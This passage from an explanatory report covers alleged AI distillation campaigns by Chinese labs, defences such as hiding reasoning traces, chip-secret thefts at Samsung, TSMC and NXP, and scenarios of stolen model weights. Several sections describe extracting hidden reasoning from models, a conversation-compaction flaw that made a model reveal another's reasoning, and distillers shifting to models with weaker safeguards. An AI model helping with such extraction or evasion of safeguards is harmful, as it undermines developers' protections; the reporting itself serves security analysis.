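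Some companies may have obtained Claude's answers without questioning it themselves. SenseTime allegedly bought transcripts from vendors who had logged other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax allegedly ran its own proxy service through a shell company.

On 30 September OpenAI reported another campaign. It had found activity dating back to the first week of July. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, the operators tried to extract hidden reasoning by manipulating their conversations with the models. They did not break OpenAI's encryption or get into a database.

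#### The replies from China

The Chinese foreign ministry responded to the advisory the next day. Chan's *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports that ministry spokesperson Mao Ning urged Washington to avoid "unfounded accusations or smears" and attributed China's progress to its own technological strength. Mao also said she had not read the specific reports, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026).

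Chen and Li (2026) quote a fuller answer from the commerce ministry in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. The ministry called the allegations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese firms. It had responded similarly over the summer, when American officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build Kimi K3. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translation by a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that distillation was widespread in both countries. Both claims can be true if each country's companies distil only their own models, but the second sounds more like a defence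 in case the denial fails.

DeepSeek had answered an earlier version of the charge during the peer review of its R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025. Its researchers said they had not trained R1 on reasoning examples copied from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that they had trained the underlying model on web pages, some of which contained text generated by other companies' AI.

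### How strong is the advisory's evidence?

The agencies' boldest claim is that distillation is the "critical core" of the six companies' work and "not a supplement" to it, which they infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. They also say that distillation significantly shortens development and reduces its cost, but they publish no measurements of either effect. To support the first claim, they would need to show how much of a student model's ability came from American models' answers, for instance by comparing the student with a similar model trained without those answers.

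The number of copied answers alone does not show how much they improved a model. DeepSeek reported that it trained V3, the model on which R1 is based, on 14.8 trillion tokens, so ten billion tokens of answers from American models would be less than 0.1 per cent of the total. But a small amount of good material can matter a great deal in post-training. DeepSeek said that the supervised fine-tuning of R1 used about 800,000 examples, and the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February 2026 would be almost a fifth of a set that size. Anthropic says its own research found large gains from fewer exchanges than the companies had collected, but it gives no figures for those gains.

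The agencies also call DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the "true cost" of distilled data. The figure is incomplete because, according to DeepSeek's own paper, it covers only the final training run and excludes earlier research. But the distilled data may have cost little. Ten billion tokens of output would cost $150,000 at Claude Sonnet 4's price of $15 per million. The agencies may instead mean the much larger amount that the American companies spent developing the teacher models.

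#### Models that did not exist yet

A more basic problem concerns dates. The agencies list twelve American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. At least eight of the twelve came out later:

- Claude 3.7, in February 2025
- the previews of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in the spring
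- Claude Sonnet 4, in May
- Grok 4, in July
- Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, in August
- Claude Sonnet 4.5, at the end of September

A model can't be trained on answers from one that doesn't exist yet, so the agencies may mean later versions of DeepSeek's models, which kept their old names when they were updated. DeepSeek released a new V3 in March 2025, a new R1 in May, V3.1 in August and V3.2 in December. That would explain most of the list. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out well after the agencies' period ends in mid-2025, and Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 fit that period only loosely. The agencies also refer to the R1 "released in early 2025" and to the training cost of the original V3.

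The most likely explanation is careless drafting that merged several campaigns into one. The mistake makes the list poor evidence that R1's success in January 2025 depended on copying. It does not show that DeepSeek was innocent, since GPT-4 and GPT-4o are also on the list and were available in time.

The entry for Moonshot is also odd. It includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published under a licence allowing almost any use, so distilling it would hardly count as extracting restricted capabilities. The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, which left 37 days to collect the data and train on it. That could be enough for a late stage of post-training, but the long account of Moonshot's campaign in Anthropic's report mentions Opus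 models but not Fable.

The evidence that large campaigns took place is stronger than the evidence for their effect. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each reported them, and Anthropic says other companies saw some of the same actors on their own systems. But all three have a commercial interest in the accusation, and no court has tested it.

### Theft, breach of terms or ordinary practice?

Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models. A customer who distils a model to build a competitor has broken a contract, which is normally a matter for a civil lawsuit. American officials and many commentators call it theft, but existing law does not clearly support them. Just Security, which favours sanctions, concedes that it is a novel question whether extracted answers count as trade secrets. A company can hardly claim that answers it sells to the public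 are secret. It has a stronger case for hidden reasoning, which it has taken measures to protect. Current American export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation either, as Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Fortune*.

Copyright does not help developers much either. American law generally does not protect machine-written text with no human author, and OpenAI's terms have long assigned to the customer whatever rights the company has in an answer.

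The way the copiers got access may be easier to prosecute than what they did with the answers. Just Security says the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the American law against unauthorised access to computers, may fit better because the copiers used false credentials, but adds that indictments against people in China would be hard to enforce. According to Anthropic, the proxy services opened accounts with stolen cards and used access keys stolen from legitimate companies. If that is right, they committed fraud even if distillation itself is acceptable. Sharing a subscription among colleagues, which the agencies list alongside these practices, is a much more ordinary offence.

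American developers also trained their models on books, articles and websites, often without asking the people who wrote them. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge had found that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. After the February disclosures, Elon Musk, whose company also trained its Grok model on other people's text, called Anthropic "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale".

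Just Security answers that the cases are not equivalent. The distillers used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts to get past restrictions. Authors can also sue American developers in American courts, while those developers have little hope of enforcing a judgment against a laboratory in China. It also argues that the American government has an interest in keeping these capabilities from the Chinese military, however the developers behaved.

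The argument about fraud is good, but it applies only to companies that used false accounts. A company that buys old transcripts from a reseller is much like a developer that downloads a scraped collection of web pages, because both use text that someone else gathered, possibly without permission. The security argument may justify government action, but it depends on who receives the capability, so it cannot establish that taking it was theft.

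### Defences and what they cost honest users

#### Watching accounts and sharing what they reveal

Because a single request looks normal, developers search for patterns across accounts. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise them to look for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and for subscriptions with usage out of proportion to their price. Anthropic tries to trace suspicious accounts to one organisation and act against them together, because banning them one at a time achieves little. It can also demand proof of identity, which means paperwork for honest users and loss of access for those who cannot or will not identify themselves.

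Developers also share technical signs of distillation with each other and with cloud companies, which helps because different copiers often use the same proxies. If only one company defends its models, copiers may switch to another company's. Anthropic says Z.ai gave up trying to distil Fable's hacking skills after the model's safeguards got in the way. According to Anthropic, Z.ai then moved to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because it judged their safeguards weaker.

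#### Giving suspects worse answers

The agencies also recommend that developers "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers, so that the answers are less useful for training. Unlike a ban, this does not immediately alert the copier to the need for another account. But a copier can compare answers from several accounts, and the agencies report that Chinese companies test the quality of what they collect in order to detect such measures.

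Mistakes are also more harmful here. A customer whose account is blocked can complain, while one who gets subtly worse answers may not know. Suppose that a service has a million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to distillers, and that its detector catches 95 per cent of these but also flags 0.5 per cent of honest accounts:

1,000 × 0.95 = 950 distillers flagged

999,000 × 0.005 = 4,995 honest accounts flagged

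About 84 per cent of the people receiving altered answers would be honest. These figures are invented, but whenever distillers are rare, even a good detector will flag many honest people. A developer could alter answers only when it has much stronger evidence, but it would then miss more distillers.

#### Hiding the reasoning

Developers have put most effort into protecting reasoning traces. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, presents such protection as a safety measure, particularly against the spread of hacking skills. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports that in OpenAI's experiments on coding and defensive security, student models trained on exact traces did better than those trained on summaries.

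Hiding a trace completely is difficult because the model often needs it again later in the conversation. Companies therefore encrypt it or give the customer a reference to it, and each feature that handles the trace is another place where it can leak. In August the paper *Stolen Thoughts* described a weakness of this kind that affected Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. OpenAI added protections, but the security company Xint found that they did not cover a feature that compresses long conversations. Mascellino (2026) reports in *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* that Xint could hide one model's reasoning in the compressed conversation and get another model to reveal it. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 23 October, about two months after Xint discovered it, and paid Xint $6,000. Xint argued that the flaw would have allowed large-scale distillation, but it did not report training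 a model on what it extracted, and there is no public evidence that a distiller used the same method.

OpenAI says its newer models are much harder to trick. In its internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra. But a low average can understate the risk from an attacker who is free to try many techniques. Anthropic describes a laboratory that sent more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique. Nearly all failed, and the laboratory then used the few successful techniques in a larger campaign.

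These protections also restrict customers. OpenAI's interface now discards hidden reasoning if someone edits an earlier message, and Anthropic stops new accounts from changing the messages that precede hidden reasoning. A programmer who edits a long conversation for innocent reasons may therefore lose the model's earlier reasoning.

O'Shei, a software blogger, objects to hiding the reasoning. He argues that customers pay for the reasoning tokens, and that the trace often shows the first sign that an AI agent has stopped following instructions, so hiding it gives a faulty agent longer to do damage. He accepts that traces are not always reliable. A summary could preserve some of the warning signs, but the customer has to rely on the developer's model to include them.

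## Theft of chip designs and chipmaking know-how

Anyone who buys an AI chip can grind it down and photograph its layers. But a modern AI chip has tens of billions of transistors or more, so a thief would usually prefer the files and know-how behind it. These are spread across several companies, because one firm typically designs the chip, another makes it, and others build the factory's machines.

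### From circuit description to finished chip

Designers first describe a circuit in a language much like a programming language. The description sets out what each part does at every tick of the chip's clock. Software translates it into a list of logic gates and the connections between them. Other software then places each gate on the chip and draws the wires. This produces a layout file with the exact shapes for every layer.

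A chip's layout has to suit the factory that will make it. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, gives its customers a design kit with rules on how thin and close together lines may be, models of how its transistors behave, and ready-made blocks of circuitry. The customer sends back a layout file, which the factory uses to make masks, the stencils through which light prints each layer onto a silicon wafer. The wafer then goes through hundreds of steps of coating, printing, etching and polishing. The process recipe lists these steps in order, with the machine and settings for each.

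| What a thief might take | Who holds it | What it reveals | What the thief still lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit description | Chip designer | How the chip works and where it may have flaws | A layout for a factory the thief can use |
| Layout file | Chip designer, factory | The finished shapes | A factory with the same process |
| Design kit | Factory, its customers | How small, fast and power-hungry the transistors are | The method of making them |
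| Process recipe | Factory; in part, machine suppliers | The steps and settings | The machines, materials and practised staff |
| Machine drawings and software | Machine maker, its suppliers | How to build or maintain the machine | Parts that only a few firms can make |

A chip layout drawn for TSMC is of little direct use in another company's factory. The circuit description is easier to adapt, because a competent team can generate a new layout from it. It may therefore be more useful than the much larger layout file to a thief who wants to make the chip elsewhere.

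### Break-ins over the network

The best-documented hacking campaign against chip firms took place in Hsinchu, the centre of Taiwan's chip industry. The Taiwanese security firm CyCraft examined more than 30,000 computers at several companies in 2018 and 2019 and repeatedly found the same hacking methods. In its *Chimera APT Threat Report* (2020), it attributed the attacks to a single group, which it named Chimera.

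CyCraft described two of the victims without naming them. At the first, the hackers logged in through the company's remote-access service with an employee's account, probably using a password from an earlier data breach. They copied the database of scrambled passwords to crack them elsewhere. At both companies, they planted a "skeleton key" in the servers that check logins. This gave them a password that worked for other people's accounts, while employees could still log in with their own. The hackers controlled their malware from servers in Google's and Microsoft's clouds, where the traffic looked innocent. They packed the files they wanted into password-protected archives.

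CyCraft was already monitoring the first company, and the malicious activity there lasted only two days. The hackers had been inside the second company's network for 13 months when the company noticed something odd during a network upgrade. Judging by the names of the stolen files, the hackers took chip documentation, product plans, software development kits and source code. CyCraft did not report any theft of process recipes, perhaps partly because many of the companies isolate their factory equipment from the office network.

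The evidence about who did it is thin. CyCraft suspected a group based in China because the methods resembled those of earlier attacks, but some of the hackers' tools were publicly available. MITRE's *Chimera* (2020), an entry in the American non-profit's catalogue of hacking groups, describes the group only as "suspected China-based".

Chimera's best-known alleged victim is NXP, a Dutch company that makes chips for cars, bank cards and passports. The hackers took chip designs from its network, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state-sponsored cyberattacks target Taiwan semiconductor industry*. The Dutch newspaper *NRC*, which revealed the breach in November 2023, reported that it lasted from late 2017 to early 2020. According to *NRC*, the hackers had again logged in to employees' accounts, using passwords leaked from other services, and NXP learned of the breach only after a hack at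 the airline Transavia led investigators to it. NXP said it had suffered no material damage. No court has tested the attribution, and no public technical report shows exactly which designs the hackers took.

More recent campaigns began with emails. *Phish and Chips*, a July 2025 report by the American security company Proofpoint, describes three groups that targeted Taiwan's chip sector between March and June of that year. One wrote to recruitment staff from hijacked Taiwanese university accounts, posing as a graduate student looking for a job. The attachment displayed a CV while it installed malware. Another group invented an investment firm and approached bank analysts who follow Taiwanese chipmakers. These analysts may know a company's plans and problems, though they don't have its process recipes. A third group used fake security warnings to collect passwords from a chip company it had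 already targeted in November 2024.

Proofpoint called all three groups Chinese state-sponsored and judged that their motive was most likely espionage. Part of its evidence was a program it had previously seen only one Chinese group use, but other details differed enough that it tracked the new activity separately. Particle News reported 15 to 20 targets and said Beijing denied any involvement. Proofpoint did not report that any company had lost a design or a recipe, so its findings are good evidence of attempts but little evidence of whether they succeeded.

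In February 2022 Lapsus$, the group that later broke into Mercor, attacked Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips. Nvidia confirmed that the intruders had taken employees' passwords and some proprietary information. Lapsus$ claimed to have a terabyte of data, including chip files, and published some of the company's source code. It demanded that Nvidia remove a limit on cryptocurrency mining from its graphics cards and make its driver software open source. Nobody has shown that a competitor built a chip from the stolen files. In August 2023 a London jury found that two teenagers had taken part in the group's attacks.

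### Thefts by insiders

Most of the chip cases that have reached a court involve people who already had access to the secrets.

#### Micron, UMC and Fujian Jinhua

In 2015 and 2016, several people left the Taiwanese subsidiary of Micron, an American maker of memory chips, for the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC. UMC then agreed to develop memory technology for Fujian Jinhua, a new Chinese state-owned company. American prosecutors said that one of those who left, an engineer, had taken more than 900 Micron files with him. In 2018 they charged UMC, Jinhua and three individuals, and valued the stolen secrets at up to $8.75 billion.

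UMC pleaded guilty in October 2020 to one count of stealing Micron's trade secrets and paid a $60 million fine. In return, prosecutors dropped the economic espionage charge against it. Jinhua, the Chinese company, went to trial without a jury, and Judge Maxine Chesney acquitted it in February 2024 because the government had not proved its case. Many summaries of Chinese chip espionage still cite the indictment as if every charge had been proved.

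#### Samsung and CXMT

The largest current case concerns ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), a Chinese company founded in Hefei in 2016. It makes DRAM, the working memory that computers and AI chips use. Samsung had just become the first company to mass-produce DRAM with an 18-nanometre process. (These figures name generations of technology and only loosely describe the size of anything on the chip.)

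South Korean prosecutors say CXMT planned the theft from the beginning. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker CXMT allegedly used a written roadmap to steal Samsung DRAM* (2026), which relays Korean reporting on court documents, describes a plan called Project Hefei. Under the plan, CXMT would have Samsung's recipe by September 2016, recruit key engineers by October, finish development in July 2017 and start making 10,000 wafers a month in August 2018.

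Former Samsung employees first tried to put together a recipe for CXMT themselves. According to a Korean newspaper's account, summarised in 채 (2026), *"100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다*, a Samsung engineer named Park then copied process information by hand onto 12 sheets of notebook paper in September 2016 and joined CXMT, which quickly completed a 615-step recipe. The order of the steps hardly changed afterwards. If the notes covered every step, each sheet held about 51, which would have left room for the order and some key settings but not much explanation. CXMT also had other material. In 2022, investigators looking into a different leak found a file with photographs of Samsung's recipe. When prosecutors charged ten people in December 2025, they said that CXMT had also obtained DRAM technology from Samsung's Korean rival SK Hynix through a supplier, as Yang reported for Reuters.

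The defendants' main argument is that engineers pooled what they remembered from their careers and did not know that anyone had stolen a document. The number of steps offers a partial test. 이 (2026), in *'CXMT 유출 혐의' 전직 삼성맨 2심 징역 5년 선고*, a report on one defendant's appeal, recounts the prosecutors' claim that CXMT's first recipe had 536 steps and that it grew to 615 after a specialist in ion implantation arrived from Korea. (Ion implantation shoots charged atoms into the silicon to change its electrical properties. 채 describes Park as a process-design engineer, so the two accounts may not be about the same person.)

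615 − 536 = 79 extra steps, or about 15 per cent more

Such a large increase soon after one person's arrival fits the prosecutors' account, but it does not prove that the extra steps came from a document. A good specialist might have added many of them from experience.

Jeon, a former Samsung manager who joined CXMT in 2016, told the appeal court that CXMT's leaders had meant to steal the recipe all along and had no plans to do their own research, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT planned to use stolen Samsung IP to develop its DRAM* (2026). He was certain that the recipe was Samsung's because CXMT ordered 1.5 trillion won worth of machines at once in 2018, which he thought no company would do with an unproven process.

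Jeon's testimony should be treated with some caution. He handled equipment budgets and said he knew nothing about the 18-nanometre process itself. At his first trial he claimed engineers could rebuild such a recipe from memory, but on appeal he said this was impossible. He also benefited from testifying in related cases, which was part of the reason the Seoul High Court cut his sentence from seven years to five on 22 October 2026.

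An appeal court had earlier sentenced Kim, CXMT's first head of development, to six years in prison, but in February 2026 the Supreme Court sent his case back because the lower court had not ruled separately on acquiring, using and passing on the secrets. Other defendants are still contesting the charges, and Park is a fugitive, apparently in China. CXMT declined to comment on the indictments in December 2025. Courts have convicted only individuals, and none has found that the Chinese government ordered the theft.

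#### TSMC and Tokyo Electron

Chen Li-ming, the thief in the most serious recent case at TSMC, had left his engineering job there for Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that supplies TSMC with chipmaking machines. From mid-2023 he met former colleagues in restaurants and private homes and asked them to log in to TSMC's systems remotely. 快科技's *台積电泄密案新进展* (2026) describes how they photographed the screens with a phone and obtained more than ten documents containing trade secrets, some about TSMC's 2-nanometre process, its most advanced at the time.

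Taiwanese prosecutors said Chen wanted to improve Tokyo Electron's etching machines so that TSMC would choose them for 2-nanometre production. Tokyo Electron dismissed him and said in August 2025 that it had found no evidence of a leak to third parties. Prosecutors later also charged the company's Taiwanese subsidiary with failing to prevent the theft.

On 30 July 2026 Taiwan's Supreme Court rejected the last appeals, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* (2026). Chen received ten years, and three other former TSMC engineers received six, three and two years. A Tokyo Electron employee who had destroyed evidence received a suspended ten-month sentence, 謝 reports in *台積電洩密案 2前工程師各判10年、6年定讞* (2026). TSMC and Tokyo Electron continue to work together. In June, TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, told shareholders that Tokyo Electron was still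 an excellent supplier, according to DIGITIMES's *日本熊本二廠2028年投產目標不變 魏哲家強調TEL仍是台積電優秀供應商* (2026).

The ten-year sentence in Taiwan was heavy for a theft allegedly meant to help sell better machines to the company it targeted. Linwei Ding got less than one year for his thefts from Google. Much of the difference comes from the Taiwanese court's use of the island's National Security Act.

#### Other cases of 2026

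In July 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged a former TSMC deputy manager with copying 21 confidential documents for use in China. They say the case grew out of an investigation into a spy network linked to the Chinese military (James, 2026, *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China*). No court has yet ruled on the accusation. If prosecutors prove it, the case will provide stronger evidence of state involvement than anything in the Tokyo Electron case.

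South Korean courts dealt with several smaller thefts. Wang (2026) reports in *Ex-SK Hynix employee gets 18 months for leaking chip secrets* that the Seoul High Court upheld an 18-month sentence for a former SK Hynix employee who leaked secrets about camera sensors while looking for work at Chinese companies, including Huawei's chip unit. The employee, who had worked at the company's office in China, downloaded documents and printed or photographed them, according to Evertiq's *Former SK hynix employee jailed for leaking information* (2026). In another case, a researcher passed wafer-polishing technology to a Chinese firm after missing a promotion. 서울신문's *승진 탈락하자 반도체 핵심기술 중국에 넘긴 연구원 항소심서 ‘실형’* (2026) reports that the appeal court upheld the researcher's prison sentence and gave some of the accomplices longer ones.

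The insiders used phones, printers and a notebook. Limits on outbound data, like those proposed for model weights, would not have stopped any of them. A company can block USB drives and monitor its network, but its engineers still need to read the process recipes to do their work.

#### ASML

ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on the most advanced chips. In November 2018 a California jury found that XTAL, a small company founded by former employees of an ASML subsidiary, had stolen ASML's software for correcting distortions in the printed patterns. The court later ordered XTAL to pay $845 million, but XTAL was already bankrupt. When a Dutch newspaper linked the theft to the Chinese government, ASML denied that it had been the victim of a national conspiracy.

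In its annual report for 2022, ASML disclosed that a former employee in China had taken data about its technology. The company did not consider the theft material to its business but said the employee might have broken export rules. In July 2025 a court in Rotterdam sentenced a Russian engineer who had worked for ASML and NXP to three years in prison for passing chipmaking information to Russia in breach of sanctions. Neither case involved a complete set of drawings for an EUV machine. A thief with those drawings would still need the machine's mirrors, which the German company Zeiss makes to a precision no other firm has matched.

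### Why a recipe is not enough

Simple arithmetic shows why a factory can do less with another firm's recipe than one might expect. Suppose a chip has to pass through 615 steps, each step has the same probability of success, and one failure ruins the chip.

| Success at each step | Chips that survive all 615 steps |
|---|---|
| 99 per cent | 0.2 per cent |
| 99.9 per cent | 54 per cent |
| 99.99 per cent | 94 per cent |

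Real steps differ in difficulty, and their failures are not independent, but a factory must still be almost perfect at every step to make money. A stolen recipe might get the thief to 99 per cent. Going further takes people who can tell from a faint pattern of defects that a pump is wearing out, or who know that one machine runs slightly hotter than a supposedly identical one beside it. This is tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and cannot easily write down.

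Even a chipmaker has trouble moving its own process between factories. Under a policy called "Copy Exactly!", Intel made each new factory match the original as closely as possible, down to the length of pipes. Intel had all the documents and could send its own engineers, but it still was not sure it knew which details mattered. A thief with 12 sheets of notes would have far more trouble reproducing the process, unless he also hired the people who ran it.

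#### The Soviet experience

The Soviet Union copied American chips for about three decades. According to the historian Chris Miller's *Chip War* (2022), Alexander Shokin, the official in charge of Soviet microelectronics, handed an engineer a Texas Instruments chip in the early 1960s and told him to copy it exactly within three months. Soviet laboratories later copied American memory chips and processors, including Intel's 8080 and 8086. They worked from stolen documents and from chips that the intelligence services had obtained.

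Soviet copies of American chips worked, but they arrived years after the originals. If the leader brings out a new generation every two years, and the copier needs four years to get a chip, analyse it and put a copy into production, the copier will always be two generations behind, however good its spies are. Soviet factories also lacked pure enough chemicals and good enough machines, and engineers can learn little from a finished chip about how to make millions of them cheaply. Miller argues that the copying strategy itself kept Soviet industry behind, because it committed engineers to following the American path.

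The Soviet Union may still have done better by copying than it would have without it. A 1985 US government paper estimated that the West's lead in microelectronics had shrunk to four to six years, from 10 to 12 in the mid-1970s. The paper was meant to win support for tighter export controls, so it may have overstated the Soviet gains. It also attributed much of the progress to Western production machines, many of which the Soviet Union had bought illegally through intermediaries. The Soviet case is therefore good evidence that copying alone does not let a country catch up, but it does not show that the thefts were useless.

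#### Did the stolen recipe speed up CXMT?

CXMT had advantages over the Soviet copiers. It could legally buy the same machines as Samsung, with help from the companies that made them. It also hired engineers who had run the process, paying them at least twice their old salaries. By the second quarter of 2026 it had 10 per cent of the world's DRAM revenue, according to *1조6000억 삼성 기술 中으로…산업스파이는 ‘간첩’일까* (박, 2026).

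Prosecutors argue that the recipe let CXMT skip much of the trial and error that a new process normally requires, as TechSpot reports. That is plausible, but the dates give it only modest support. By the prosecutors' account, CXMT got the recipe in 2016 and achieved production in 2023:

2023 − 2016 = 7 years

CXMT took longer to copy the process than the five years Samsung had needed to develop it. That comparison understates the prosecutors' case, because Samsung already had factories and decades of experience and CXMT had neither. The date is also open to dispute, because CXMT announced in 2019 that it was producing memory with a process of about 19 nanometres. That would shorten the gap to three years, about a year longer than the Project Hefei timetable allowed.

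Samsung's recipe probably saved CXMT years, but the public evidence does not show how many, since there is no way to observe how CXMT would have progressed without it. CXMT also had a legal head start. It said it had acquired a large archive of technical documents from Qimonda, a German memory maker that went bankrupt in 2009. Qimonda's technology was several generations old by the time CXMT acquired it, so it could not have supplied an 18-nanometre recipe, but it makes it harder to work out how much of CXMT's progress came from theft.

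The prosecutors' estimate of the damage is weaker. Chen and Hsiao report in *Samsung ex-employees indicted for leaking DRAM tech to CXMT* that prosecutors put Samsung's lost revenue at about 5 trillion won ($3.56 billion) in 2024 alone. CXMT's revenue that year was about 24 billion yuan (roughly $3.4 billion), so the estimate would be about right if all of CXMT's customers would otherwise have bought from Samsung at the same price. Many would surely have gone to SK Hynix or Micron. Extra supply from CXMT may also have lowered the price of Samsung's chips, but the prosecutors would need to show that separately.

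### Three things a thief can gain

#### Money

Stolen know-how spares a chipmaker part of the cost of research. Samsung spent 1.6 trillion won on its 18-nanometre process. Prosecutors say that three of the engineers who worked for CXMT earned between 1.5 and 3 billion won each over four to six years. If all ten people indicted in December 2025 had earned 3 billion won, the total would have been 30 billion won, less than 2 per cent of what Samsung spent. Theft could not spare CXMT the cost of machines, on which it spent 1.5 trillion won in 2018.

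The savings also depend on who the thief is. Chinese factories would have little immediate use for much of TSMC's 2-nanometre recipe, because it requires EUV machines, which they cannot buy. A supplier like Tokyo Electron could use even a few pages of it to adjust a machine it already makes.

#### A way around export controls

For a country under export controls, a stolen secret can be worth more than the money it saves, because the country may have no legal way to buy the product. Chip designs are of limited help to China, which has capable designers of its own, at Huawei for instance. Its main difficulty is making advanced chips in large numbers, and manufacturing recipes and drawings of chipmaking machines help directly with that.

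The DRAM case matters for AI mainly because of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of DRAM chips placed next to an AI processor to feed it data quickly. The United States has restricted sales of advanced HBM to China since December 2024. Korean prosecutors say that Samsung's stolen process gave CXMT a basis for developing its own HBM. However, a DRAM manufacturing process covers only how to make the chips, not how to connect a dozen of them vertically without ruining some.

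Export controls can also make stolen chipmaking know-how useless. In October 2018, before any court had heard the Micron case, the American government barred its companies from supplying Jinhua. American engineers installing machines at the factory went home, and plans for mass production stalled. CXMT fared better because it bought its machines while it was still allowed to.

Drawings of the machines would be the most valuable thing for a country in this position to steal, but they are also the hardest to use. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype EUV machine. The team included former ASML engineers, whose experience may have been more useful to the project than any file. The prototype could generate extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip, and people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for one.

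#### Flaws in chips that others use

A spy doesn't need a factory to look for weaknesses in a chip design, so the thefts from NXP and the Taiwanese designers are more worrying than the thieves' lack of one would suggest. NXP may be right that nobody can easily reproduce its chips from the stolen designs, but somebody could still study the designs for ways to attack bank cards or passports.

NXP kept secret the encryption method in its older Mifare Classic chip, which London and many other cities used in their travel cards. In 2007 and 2008, researchers worked out the method, partly by photographing the chip's layers under a microscope, and found it so weak that they could clone cards. They stole nothing from NXP, but with the design files they could have worked out the method without photographing the chip.

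Stolen signing keys can do harm even sooner. After the Nvidia breach, criminals used two of the company's leaked signing certificates to make malware look like genuine Nvidia software. The certificates had expired, but Windows still accepted them for some drivers.

A flaw in a chip could expose the AI models that run on it. Confidential computing relies on the chip to keep model weights encrypted outside a protected area, and a spy with the chip's circuit description could search it for a flaw that gives access to them. No public case shows that a state has done this with stolen Nvidia files. A state that had found such a flaw would have good reason to keep it secret, so Nvidia's customers would continue to trust the chip.

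## How much a theft speeds up a rival

Theft ought to help a rival more in AI than in chipmaking, because a state with stolen weights could be running the model within weeks, while a chipmaker with a stolen recipe may still need years to produce working chips. But the victim keeps improving its models while the stolen copy stays the same. AI security researchers disagree about how much a rival can do with the copy before it is out of date.

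### Why a theft might matter a great deal

A government that steals weights saves the cost of training and gets a model without safeguards. It also gains intelligence about its opponent, because it can test the copy for as long as it likes and learn what the opponent's hackers and analysts can do with the same model. It could use the copy to find flaws in its own networks and repair them before the opponent exploits them.

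None of this would put a rival in the lead. The argument that a theft could change who leads depends on AI that helps with AI research. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) makes that argument through a fictional story meant as a forecast. In the story, the Chinese company DeepCent is about six months behind the American company OpenBrain, and China has about 12 per cent of the world's computing power for AI. OpenBrain's model Agent-1 lets it make progress on algorithms 50 per cent faster than it would without AI. *AI 2027* estimates that if China stole Agent-1, Chinese research could also go nearly 50 per cent faster.

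In the story, China's leaders hesitate to steal a model because they expect OpenBrain to notice and tighten its security. They may get only one chance, and a later model would be worth more. In February 2027 they steal Agent-2, which triples the pace of OpenBrain's work on algorithms, and DeepCent rushes to get it running. A later scenario, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, includes a similar theft for a company more than six months behind.

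These multipliers sound larger than they are, because they apply only to algorithms. The writers attribute about half of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to more computing power, which a stolen model does not supply. If the two halves simply add up, the overall pace of progress would be:

With Agent-1: 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.25 times the normal pace

With Agent-2: 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2 times the normal pace

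The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group named after RAND's highest security level, makes the same argument without using a story. Its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) argues that as a laboratory comes close to automating its research, its best model becomes more valuable for internal research than as a product. States would then have strong incentives to steal such a model, or to keep their rivals from having one.

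The task force promotes strong security, so it can be expected to stress the danger. But AI already seems to be speeding up research at one leading company. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the capabilities of Anthropic's models were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks AI's contribution to research probably explains most of the increase. Mowshowitz, a blogger who expects very rapid progress, reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that METR's range of uncertainty runs from about 1.3 to 3 times. He puts this acceleration several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*.

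### Why it might matter less

The opposing case has fewer committed advocates. Banerjee makes several of its points in a short blog post, *Why Steal Model Weights?*, but still thinks some thefts would be very valuable.

Stolen weights lose their value quickly, partly because free models catch up with them. In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, and found it about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025. Someone who stole GPT-5 on the day of its release would therefore have had little advantage eight months later over someone who downloaded a free model. For this reason, Banerjee doubts that a thief could sell a model to another government for much money.

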